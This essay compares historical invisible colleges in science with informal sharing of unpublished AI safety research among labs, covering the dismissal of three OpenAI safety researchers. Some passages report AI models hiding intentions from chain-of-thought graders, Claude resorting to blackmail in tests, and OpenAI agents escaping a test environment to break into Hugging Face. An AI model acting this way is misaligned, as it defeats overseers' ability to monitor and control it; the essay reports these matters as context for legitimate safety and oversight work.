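# Invisible colleges in science as a precedent for informal AI safety networks

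## What is an invisible college?

An invisible college is an informal network of researchers in one field who share results outside publication. Members write to one another, visit one another's laboratories and read one another's drafts, so they can learn of a result months before a journal prints it. Such networks usually have no officers and no membership list. Robert Boyle, the Anglo-Irish natural philosopher, used the phrase in the 1640s for a group of his acquaintances. Sociologists began using it much more broadly in the 1960s, and they and later historians studied how these networks worked in twentieth-century science. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety also share some of what they know through personal contact, and the older networks may help show how that affects a field.

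### Boyle's letters

The phrase "invisible college" comes from three letters by Boyle, which Webster (1974), in *New Light on the Invisible College*, dates to October 1646, February 1647 and May 1647. Boyle was nineteen when he wrote the first, to his former tutor Isaac Marcombes. The others went to Francis Tallents, a fellow of Magdalene College, Cambridge, and to Samuel Hartlib, a Londoner who collected and passed on news of learning and inventions. Boyle told Marcombes that he was studying natural philosophy, mechanics and husbandry on the principles of a college that "values no knowledge, but as it hath a tendency to use", as quoted in Technical Education Matters' *The Invisible College (1645-1658)* (2010). He wrote that Marcombes would be very welcome at "our invisible college" if he brought good recipes or choice books on these subjects.

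Historians disagree about who the other members were. In the short biography *Boyle, Robert*, Hunter (2004) finds only "vague clues" in the letters to the college's members and aims. Thomas Birch, who edited Boyle's works in the eighteenth century, took the college to be a London group that the mathematician John Wallis had described. Wallis's group met weekly from about 1645, on a fixed day and hour, with a penalty and a weekly contribution towards the cost of experiments. Birch was guessing, since he wrote "probably" in 1744 and "seems to be" in 1756, as Webster noticed. Many historians followed him anyway, and popular accounts such as MacTutor's *The Royal Society* still treat the two groups as one. Other scholars have pointed to Hartlib's circle, which was lobbying Parliament for a central office of information. Webster put Benjamin Worsley, a medical man who petitioned Parliament in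 1646 about a new way of making saltpetre, near the centre.

The quarrel matters much less for the modern term than for historians of the Royal Society, the scientific academy that began meeting in London in November 1660. Hunter (2010), in *The Setting up of The Royal Society*, treats yet another group, the one John Wilkins gathered at Oxford, as the academy's main precursor. Webster himself remarked that people had come to apply the term "almost indiscriminately" to any informal group of scientists, and he expected them to continue regardless of his findings.

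In September 1661 Robert Moray, one of the Society's founders, wrote to the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens about its plans to print its work. He promised that Huygens would be among the first to receive copies, and said he could privately pass on anything the Society withheld from print. In March 1665 Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, published the first issue of *Philosophical Transactions*, now the longest-running scientific journal. According to *Boyle's Monsters, 1665* in The Scientist, he chose its contents from the letters that members sent him, and often summarised them himself, so the journal initially served to share this correspondence with more readers.

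Within a few years of giving informal networks their name, Boyle was arguing in print against keeping useful knowledge private. His first published work, which he almost certainly wrote in 1649 and which came out in 1655, was an appeal to Hartlib for the "free and generous communication" of medical secrets and recipes.

### Price and Crane

The modern meaning comes from Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale. Price (1963) gave a chapter to invisible colleges in his published lectures, *Little Science, Big Science*. Two years later, in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) had a way of looking for them in the literature. He treated each reference in a scientific paper as a link to an earlier paper. Many references were scattered over the whole archive of science, but others went to work from the previous few years. These linked recent papers into clusters,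 with many citations inside each cluster and few between clusters. A typical cluster represented about 100 authors, within a factor of two. Price wrote that such a cluster "may often be identified" with the invisible college at work in the field.

That "may often" is an important qualification, because people can cite one another for years without meeting. Price left the statistics out of the 1965 paper and gave no count of how often a cluster of citations matched a circle of people who were in touch.

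Price brought together a handful of researchers, including the sociologist Diana Crane, at a small conference in his office to work on this. In *How Scientists Communicate* (1989), Crane recalled that they started by asking whether scientists talked to one another about their research, and whether they formed groups in any meaningful sense or "simply read each other's work". Citation counts cannot settle that, so the sociologists set out to trace personal ties. They found a distinctive kind of social structure, and Crane's book *Invisible Colleges* (1972) built a general model of how it grows and changes along with a research field.

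Crane acknowledged that the model was "highly speculative", that the data were very limited, and that each study captured its field at a single moment although the model described change over time. The early work also focused far more on how scientists communicated than on what they told one another. Crane thought later studies had mostly supported the book, but she was judging her own work.

The term "invisible college" therefore has three different meanings: Boyle's circle of acquaintances, Price's cluster of papers and Crane's network of personal ties. Crane's meaning is the relevant one for questions about who hears what and when, because a researcher can be at the center of a citation cluster and still learn of every result from the journals.

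### What journals do well, and what conversation does well

Formal communication is material anyone can look up, such as journal articles, books and papers in open online archives. Informal communication includes drafts, letters, visits, telephone calls and conversations in conference corridors. Researchers get it only if somebody thinks to send it to them or they are there to ask. Preprints, which are papers that circulate before or without journal review, can be either. A preprint mailed to a list of colleagues is informal, while the same text in an open archive is formal because anyone can look it up.

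Researchers who receive a field's unpublished results through personal contacts are insiders, and the rest are outsiders, regardless of ability.

Herbert Menzel's *Planned and Unplanned Scientific Communication* gives the best early explanation of why informal communication persists despite all the effort that goes into journals and indexes. Menzel, a sociologist at Columbia University, reported on interviews with 77 biochemists, chemists and zoologists at one prominent American university in the late 1950s. The interviewers kept changing the questions during this pilot study, and Menzel warned readers not to treat his counts as reliable findings, even about the three departments concerned. The study is therefore more useful for its cases and reasoning than for its numbers.

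In answer to one question, scientists described the last time that information they hadn't been looking for turned out to bear on their work. Menzel excluded information from routine reading, meetings and ordinary talk with departmental colleagues, which left 35 accounts. In one, a zoologist who had gone to another institute to buy some wire happened to mention a recording problem that, by his account, had baffled scientists for twenty years, and the man selling the wire gave him the hint that solved it. In another, a biochemist had started a new project because of a German scientist's positive results. The German had sent them, unpublished, to someone in America who knew the biochemist's interests, and they appeared in print half a year later. In this report, "head start" means the time between insiders learning of a result and its becoming available to everyone, which was half a year in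 the biochemist's case.

About half of the messages that reached people through such personal contacts were already in print, but the recipients had missed them. So contacts both passed on information before the journals published it and told people which parts of the existing literature they ought to read.

Menzel's explanation starts with specialisation. Each researcher defines his subject differently, so no journal or index can sort papers to suit them all. A scientist can try to scan everything within his narrow field, but beyond it he relies on friends in neighbouring specialties who know what he is looking for. Any one tip reaches him by luck, but a department whose members consult, travel, sit on committees and write letters will pick up a great many items, most of which will interest a colleague. The group can therefore have a nearly regular supply of information, which is why Menzel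 wanted to study the whole system of exchange, including gossip.

He also asked the scientists about the last time they had gone beyond the literature to answer a definite question. Of 28 such searches, 18 were for information that was unlikely to be in print or very hard to find there, mostly practical details about techniques. One zoologist could not get a published method for measuring a substance in blood to work. He wrote to the inventor, then telephoned him, and gathered that the inventor was having trouble with it too. At a meeting in Europe, he met a man who had used a modified version and gave him the name of the biochemist in New York who had devised it, which solved the problem. The solution had already existed not far from him, but he could not have found it through any index.

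As a result, formal and informal channels came to serve different purposes. Journals and indexes work best for a scientist who knows exactly what he is looking for. For information whose relevance a scientist cannot foresee, Menzel thought the informal system, "inefficient though it may be", was about as reliable as anything available. Scientists also get know-how mostly by asking other people.

Menzel listed several possible reasons why know-how stays out of print. Authors may think that too few people would use it, or that it is trivial or beneath the dignity of a journal. Writing it up to the standards for reporting a finding may be too laborious. Or its holder may be unable to put it into words concisely, so that the learner has to see it done. Only this last case is tacit knowledge, which its holder cannot fully write down and which passes mainly by contact. Menzel suggested that a special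 journal for techniques might get the "trivial" details into print. He thought the only way to spread know-how that has to be shown was to give more people personal access to those who have it.

His study has one large gap, which he pointed out himself. Everyone he interviewed worked at a leading university and had experts within reach. He wanted to know what scientists "in less favored positions" did when they had the same questions and nobody to ask, but he had no data on them. His interviews are good evidence of what scientists learn through personal contact, but they don't show how much scientists are held back by not having it.

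### AI safety research and the three claims

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, they malfunction, or they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Some researchers test models for dangerous abilities. Others try to work out what happens inside neural networks, look for training methods that make models honest, or design safeguards meant to hold even where training has failed. Many work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, such as the University of California, Berkeley, or at nonprofits, such as Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Governments have also set up institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute. A researcher's employer can greatly affect which models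 she may examine and which drafts she sees.

Whether the older invisible colleges are a useful precedent for this field depends on three claims about them, any of which could be wrong.

Informal networks speed up their members. Menzel's biochemist, for example, began a project half a year before he could have read about the German results. But one case is weak evidence, and able scientists attract correspondents, so if well-connected people do better work, their connections may be a result of that work. Useful evidence compares when insiders and outsiders heard of the same result, and shows whether the gap affected what they achieved.

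Informal networks exclude people along lines unrelated to merit, but their small size alone does not prove this. Price estimated that in a country with a million publishing scientists, about a thousand would produce half of the literature, and probably 70 to 80 per cent of what was important in it. A network of just those thousand would exclude nearly everyone, yet the selection might still be fair. Evidence for the claim would have to show that people of similar ability had different access because of where they worked, who had taught them, or their sex, race or country. Menzel's findings suggest how this could happen without anybody intending it. In 14 of the 29 inquiries whose recipients he classified, the scientist asked someone he already knew who was not a leading expert: a former fellow student, an old laboratory colleague, or an acquaintance from a conference. If people also tend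 to form ties with others like themselves, beyond what group sizes alone would produce (sociologists call this homophily), then asking people they already know will favour some kinds of people over others.

Fields can widen access without losing the speed of personal contact, but Menzel pointed out that each further person who learns something this way takes up more of the source's time. He concluded that an item should be in print if a great many people could use it. If only a moderate number could, he thought it might make more sense to help them find the right person to ask, for instance through newsletters with short notices of work in progress, small conferences, or more visits between institutions. A cheap and quick way of circulating drafts to everyone would ease the problem for results that can be fully written down. It would do far less for the zoologist with the blood test, who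 had the published method but could not make it work.

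## How does unpublished safety knowledge travel among AI researchers today?

Menzel asked scientists where their last useful piece of news had come from. The evidence for AI safety is patchier. It comes mainly from journalists, forum posts and a few researchers who later wrote up an exchange, and many insiders who describe the labs do so anonymously. It shows which informal channels exist but gives little idea of how much research passes through each.

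### Documents, chat groups and dinners

A researcher with an idea she doesn't want to publish can put it in a Google Doc and send the link to people she trusts. In the September 2022 forum post *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a newly funded safety researcher wrote that this was the only arrangement they knew of for work that ought to stay private. They thought it would be hard to expand safely, and it was little use to anyone without contacts. In one of the post's hypothetical cases, an independent researcher discovers a training trick that might help safety work but could also make any company's models much more capable. The researcher doesn't know whom to tell, and telling the wrong person could do great harm.

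One proposal was for a central hub that would accept private work from anyone but let only approved people read it. It came to nothing. None of the dozen or so people its author asked was keen to read submissions and put researchers in touch with one another. The author also came to expect that staff of large organisations would submit only what they would have published anyway.

When researchers share ideas in private documents, one circle can be unaware of what another believes. A forum writer who obtained a small sample of unpublished Google Docs on AI governance found that they all seemed to be based on the assumption that a reasonable amount of safety work would make advanced AI both safe and competitive, so the main problem was to stop developers from skimping on it. Meanwhile, technical safety researchers had begun to doubt that any feasible amount would be enough. Another participant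 in the discussion had a very different impression of the two groups, but didn't try to resolve the disagreement because that would have meant discussing particular people.

Chat groups in shared workspaces reach more people at once. At Constellation, a workspace in Berkeley, California, people from many AI safety organisations can talk to one another on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A visitor who had last spent much time there in September 2023 asked on Slack how the field had changed since then, and the replies described which research directions were gaining ground. One anonymous contributor listed unpublished work by Redwood Research among the better recent demonstrations of misaligned models. Another had heard rumours of unsuccessful, unpublished experiments in scalable oversight (the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check). A researcher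 who hears such a rumour may decide not to repeat the experiments, but she can't learn from it what went wrong. The visitor later posted a lightly edited copy of the replies on a public forum, with the contributors' permission.

Staff of rival labs also talk privately. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts, and many met in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. The reporters relied on a dozen unnamed employees, two of whom said that some colleagues joked about having lost count of their private group chats on AI safety. But these conversations were about whether to slow AI development and how to organise, and the reporters gave no example of a technical result passing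 between companies. The report is good evidence that people at rival labs can reach one another privately, but weaker evidence that they share research this way.

Public accounts of what people learn at invited workshops are scarcer still, so it is hard to say how much those matter.

Many of these contacts are friendships. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, nearly every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier lab. Researchers also take their know-how with them when they change employers. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year before August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to data from the research firm Zeki in Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups,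 new data show* (2026).

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, speaking anonymously in 2025, said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", but gave no example and did not say how or when one had spread. The claim is plausible for labs whose staff live near one another and change jobs between labs. There is much less reason to expect such news to reach a researcher in China, or one in Montreal who knows nobody at the labs.

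### One draft and its first readers

OpenAI and the outside readers of one of its drafts both published their part of the exchange in 2026, so the draft's path can be traced. The draft concerned reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call these steps the chain of thought and read them for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. During reinforcement learning, a grader, often another model, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader can see the chain of thought and lowers the score when it reveals bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them.

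OpenAI built a system to detect this mistake and found cases in the training of several models it had already released. Five of its researchers wrote up the findings. According to the newsletter Ninzaverse, their outside reviewers were Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

Redwood Research had a draft of OpenAI's post for only about a week before publishing its assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer at first struggled to judge key claims because OpenAI had left out crucial information. OpenAI staff then edited the post to answer the most important questions, so readers of the published version benefited from a conversation they hadn't been part of.

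OpenAI still kept some information private. The reviewer worried, for example, that a model that had revealed a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts might have learned not to reveal it. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They also withheld the total amount of reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer considered this the most important omission, because even a tiny fraction of a huge training run might exceed the amount used in almost all experiments on how quickly training degrades a chain of thought.

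The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and judged that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the worry that the discovery would otherwise have added about releasing the models. But the evidence would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. An early reader can therefore have more access than the public but still less than the authors.

The exchange may be unrepresentative because it went well. Researchers are more likely to write about a draft that a company improved and released than about one it dropped.

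### Why results stay unpublished

Much safety work probably stays unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and some results seem too small to be worth writing up. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. In 2023, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning venues. Some said they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. Others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, which suggests that informal contact had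 replaced papers for them.

Competition affects safety results because they are hard to separate from product secrets. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, began as a safety technique and then helped turn language models into profitable chatbots. A better way of supervising models may well also be a way of building better ones. The 2022 post on private sharing describes a hypothetical employee whose company has no commercial use for a safety finding but won't release it because it might give away future products. The omission in OpenAI's post on graders is an actual case of commercial secrecy keeping a fact out of a safety publication.

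Labs also have reason to fear embarrassment. Anthropic's reports in 2025 that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests drew hostile press coverage, and some observers thought the company suffered for being more open than its competitors. If other companies see rivals punished for disclosure, they may decide it is safer to keep similar results to themselves.

Some results could help people do harm. A working method of getting past a model's safeguards helps both those who want to repair them and those who want to abuse the model. One researcher in the discussion beneath the 2022 post had abandoned several lines of work because the results might have been dangerous to share, which left not even a private document to pass on.

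Outsiders usually can't tell which of these reasons applies. A company might cite misuse when it is mainly worried about its reputation, and a paper that never appears may be unfinished. Most unpublished work probably stays that way because staff lack time or the results are modest. The accounts of prepublication review matter because they describe papers that their authors did want to publish.

### Prepublication review at three labs

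OpenAI's review process has attracted the most detailed complaints, nearly all of them anonymous. One former employee described it to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than the quality of the work. He said this affected which projects people took on, since nobody wants to spend months on work they expect they can't publish. A former researcher also told the magazine that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

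A former policy researcher, also speaking anonymously, similarly said that approval had become harder to get over several years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work wasn't published and that the company should do more to publish it. He did not say that reviewers had blocked it.

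Other former employees were less critical. Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he thought this would be harder now. Another said that the Superalignment team, an OpenAI group that worked on controlling very capable AI, had mostly been free to publish before the company disbanded it. OpenAI also published its mistake with the graders. The complaints are consistent with one another, but they come from a few people who left, and they don't show how many papers the company stopped.

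The restrictions at Google DeepMind are better known because the Financial Times reported on them in April 2025. Its reporters spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two unnamed people said researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The embargo alone would give people inside the company about the same head start as Menzel's biochemist had.

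The embargo applied to papers of commercial value, and the reports don't establish how often these included safety work. A separate allegation is more relevant to safety. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said that DeepMind had held back papers showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and papers exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Users and outside researchers would have wanted to know about both. DeepMind has still published major safety work, including a long paper on its approach to the risks of human-level AI. Zeki's researchers suggested to Fortune that the stricter rules had made DeepMind less attractive to scientists, but their evidence is that its appeal declined at about the same time as the rules tightened.

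The reports about Anthropic are the most favourable but have the least evidence behind them. A prominent researcher there said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, although not everything was published. Another said in 2025 that staff were "generally very free to publish" but weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it. Both were anonymous current employees, and neither described a particular decision. Two conversations are not enough to conclude that Anthropic withholds less than its competitors.

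### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into how they handled sensitive information. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had worked on chain-of-thought monitoring. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. Its co-authors included Wang and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the summer of 2026, some AI company employees were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a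 proposal that companies not adopt them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

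Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt about a security incident. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed METR to conduct a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the logs, and Korbak said the two communicated on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. There was already friction over access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak told colleagues that METR might not see enough.

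On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki publicly called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

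The three researchers OpenAI fired said it gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said communicating with METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) carried both accounts. Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. She also said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that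 this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They denied being The Information's source and wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, 2026). Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, likewise denied leaking confidential information to The Information. Korbak believed OpenAI had dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

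OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that raising safety concerns had played any part, saying the company did not fire people for that and was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the researchers that keeping models monitorable required an industry-wide commitment. They declined to go into detail because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

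Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni were in contact with someone outside OpenAI, that some of this contact took place on Signal, and that some of the messages were set to disappear. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. A leaker would also use them, and they leave an honest user with less evidence to defend himself. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had authorised these conversations and whether anyone shared confidential information in them. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't release without exposing the secrets at issue. The researchers have given a more specific account, but they have an interest in how people judge their conduct. Without the messages or the findings of the investigation, an outsider can't tell which account is right.

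The dismissals could discourage informal contact even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because other employees don't know exactly which conduct the company considered unacceptable. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He asked companies for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. So far the evidence for this effect comes mainly from the dismissed researchers. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

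By late November OpenAI did not appear to have explained the further breach of trust. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in the same period as California sued it over its safety practices. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, reported that all three former employees objected that the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to hide. Balesni recalled that in his last week he had seen auditors negotiating for slightly better access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already promised them access like an employee's. Zvi noted that under the new agreements OpenAI limits which employees the assessors may talk to. They also cannot use OpenAI's Slack, where Korbak and Greenblatt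 had held some of their conversations during the Hugging Face inquiry.

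## What passes through personal contact that papers leave out?

OpenAI's limits on whom its outside assessors may talk to would matter little if the assessors could get everything they needed from documents. Menzel's zoologist had trouble with his blood test, which suggests that written accounts can leave out a great deal. From the mid-1960s, sociologists tried to map who talked to whom in a field. One of them, Harry Collins of the University of Bath, followed a single device from laboratory to laboratory to find out what its builders got from one another.

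### The core and the periphery

In 1966 Price and Donald Beaver published a study of collaboration in one of the groups through which the US National Institutes of Health circulated unpublished papers. They found a small core of very active authors and a much larger number of people linked to the group mainly by having worked with someone in the core.

Crane asked researchers directly about their contacts. She surveyed mathematicians studying finite groups, a topic in algebra, and sociologists studying how farmers adopt new methods. She looked at ties between teachers and students and between co-authors, and at the colleagues respondents named as contacts or influences.

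In a 1969 article, Crane set two tests for whether a research area had any social organisation. Its authors should have more ties with one another than with people who had not published in it, and some authors should be much more involved than others. The area she examined failed the first test because its authors named outsiders as often as they named one another, which suggests they were not a closed group. But they did differ in how involved they were. The Science and Society Blog's *Diana Crane* (2011) summarises her invisible college as an elite of highly productive scientists who were in touch with one another and central to communication across the area. A newcomer who knew one of them could hear much of the field's news second hand.

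The core may partly be a product of how researchers counted. Chubin (1985), in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, drew on a bibliography of more than 300 works about research communities. He pointed out that a specialty has no natural boundary, so anyone studying it has to decide which publications to include. The few people who publish on the topic continually will then look central, and the larger number who come and go will look peripheral. Chubin warned against concluding that the peripheral researchers contributed nothing important. Researchers sometimes belong to two or three groups at once, so someone peripheral in one field may be central in another.

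That objection applies more to Price and Beaver, who studied a set of papers, than to Crane, who asked people about their ties. But Crane acknowledged that scientists answering a questionnaire might forget some contacts and might be more likely to report prestigious ones. The second bias would make an elite core appear even where contacts were spread more evenly.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, added that the contacts people remember best may not be the ones that matter most. He drew on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that acquaintances often carry ideas between groups that have no closer connection. He also thought a study of sleep researchers had used an arbitrary threshold when it counted two people as linked if one had contacted the other at least three times in a year. He noted that a single extra link could join two cliques into one.

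### Learning to build a laser

Collins's main complaint was that a map of contacts doesn't show what passes between people. He therefore studied the building of a laser, because he could tell whether useful knowledge had arrived by whether the laser worked.

The TEA laser ("transversely excited atmospheric") is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. Physicists wanted higher pressures to get more power, but the electrical discharge that drives the laser tended to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called "Origin", avoided this by firing very short pulses across the laser's axis. It had a working device early in 1968 and announced it two years later, when the design was no longer secret. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days, with equipment costing perhaps £500 to £2,000.

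In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, by asking each one for the names of others. He then checked whether he had missed any. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country turned up three of the seven, a search of grant applications four, and a search for papers citing the original articles only one. The last result counts against Price's method of finding invisible colleges through citations, at least in a field so new.

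Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, and none had succeeded, even with preprints and internal reports. The early articles were mainly claims to priority, and a scientist at Origin told him that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Often their scientists went home, failed, and had to visit or telephone again.

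One reason was that the people who had built working lasers did not know which details mattered. Only because of his previous experience did a scientist at Origin realise that another laboratory's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant. Treating an unimportant detail as essential could do just as much harm. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. A paper could have included this in a single sentence if anyone had known that readers needed it.

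Not everyone could pass the skill on, either. Collins heard of two attempts to learn it from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

Scientists also kept things back on purpose. Some showed visitors only part of the equipment, though no laboratory refused a visit outright and nearly all told Collins that anyone was welcome to look around. Others answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could leave without the important information. Scientists admitted this to Collins only under detailed technical questioning. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a host is hiding something or doesn't know it matters.

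Competition explains much of this reticence. The most helpful British laboratory was a government defence establishment that Collins called "Grimbledon", which was so far ahead that it had little to fear from the universities. The other laboratories learned from Grimbledon or from North America, and hardly from one another. Yet Collins estimated that cooperation over the electrodes alone could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. He told the laboratories who else was working on the laser, but none of them contacted the others.

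Of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped, all but one grew out of an earlier exchange of information or a direct or indirect acquaintance. In one case, a scientist at the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone who worked in another department of the laboratory that provided it. The exception, a group that simply wrote a letter, had a fragile relationship with its source until the group began placing students there.

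All this took up a lot of the experts' time, as Menzel had expected. One of the laser's inventors said that requests for talks and conference appearances had stopped his development programme for a full year. He reckoned he had travelled 86,000 miles in that time.

Collins warned that he had picked a favourable example. The field was new, so hardly anyone had learned the relevant skills as a student, and much of the know-how was in equipment he could see. Surveys had found that theorists weren't aware of getting much from informal contacts. Collins replied that people can be unaware of where their knowledge came from. That may be true, but it makes his wider claim hard to test, since a theorist's denial no longer counts against it.

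### David's model of a network

If researchers depend on personal contact, their habits of sharing could affect how well a whole field works. Paul David, an economist at Oxford and Stanford, tried to analyse this effect mathematically in *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'* (1997). He cited Collins's laser study as evidence that such contact was necessary, but overstated it by writing that only scientists who had spent time in a laboratory with a working laser could reproduce it. By Collins's account, some laboratories relied on short visits and telephone calls, and only four of the twelve transfers involved a longer stay.

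David first asked why rivals would share anything. Suppose two researchers are racing to solve a problem with two parts, and each has solved a different part. If both share, both can start writing up the result. If only one shares, the other alone has the full solution. In a single encounter, each does better by withholding, whether or not the other shares, so both withhold and lose time to other competitors. But if they expect to deal with each other again, sharing can be the better choice, because either can punish a refusal by refusing next time.

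A group can punish a member who trades its secrets elsewhere by shutting him out, but only if it can work out who did it, which is easier when the group is small. Because this threat makes sharing safe, members have a reason to keep the group small even if they have nothing against outsiders. Collins's laboratories behaved somewhat like this, since nearly all preferred to give information to people with something to offer in return.

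The main model describes how opinion forms in a field. Each agent is a researcher or research group with a fixed set of neighbours, and considers a scientific statement either reliable or unreliable. At random moments, a researcher consults her neighbours and adopts an opinion with a probability equal to its share among them. If two of her three neighbours accept the statement, she accepts it with probability 2/3. This is equivalent to copying one randomly chosen neighbour, and mathematicians call it the "voter model".

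David defended this rule by considering reputations. Let *a* be the payoff for being right along with one's colleagues, *b* for being wrong with them, *c* for being wrong alone and *d* for being right alone. He assumed that *d* > *a* > *b* > *c*. If *q* is the chance that the field eventually sides with the local majority, agreeing with the majority pays better when

*q*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *q*)(*d* − *b*).

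Being right alone would bring a researcher the most glory. The researcher may still conform if the majority will probably prevail and the penalty for being wrong alone is severe enough.

Under the copying rule, everyone in a finite, connected network ends up with the same opinion, and after that nothing can change. Suppose *k* of *n* researchers accept the statement at the start. In a symmetric network, each researcher is as likely to copy a given neighbour as that neighbour is to copy her, so the expected number of believers stays at *k*. At the end, the number is either *n* or zero. If *p* is the probability that everyone accepts the statement, then *pn* = *k*, so *p* = *k*/*n*. If 70 out of 100 researchers initially believe a false statement, the field has a 70 per cent chance of settling on it.

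David then considered what happens if some researchers never pass on what they know. Below a critical level of openness, an idea has no chance of spreading through the whole network. A given percentage drop in the number of people willing to share does more damage than the same drop in the number of working channels, because a silent researcher blocks every route through her. A field can't easily tell where the critical level is until it has fallen below it, so David thought a strong norm of disclosure was a sensible precaution.

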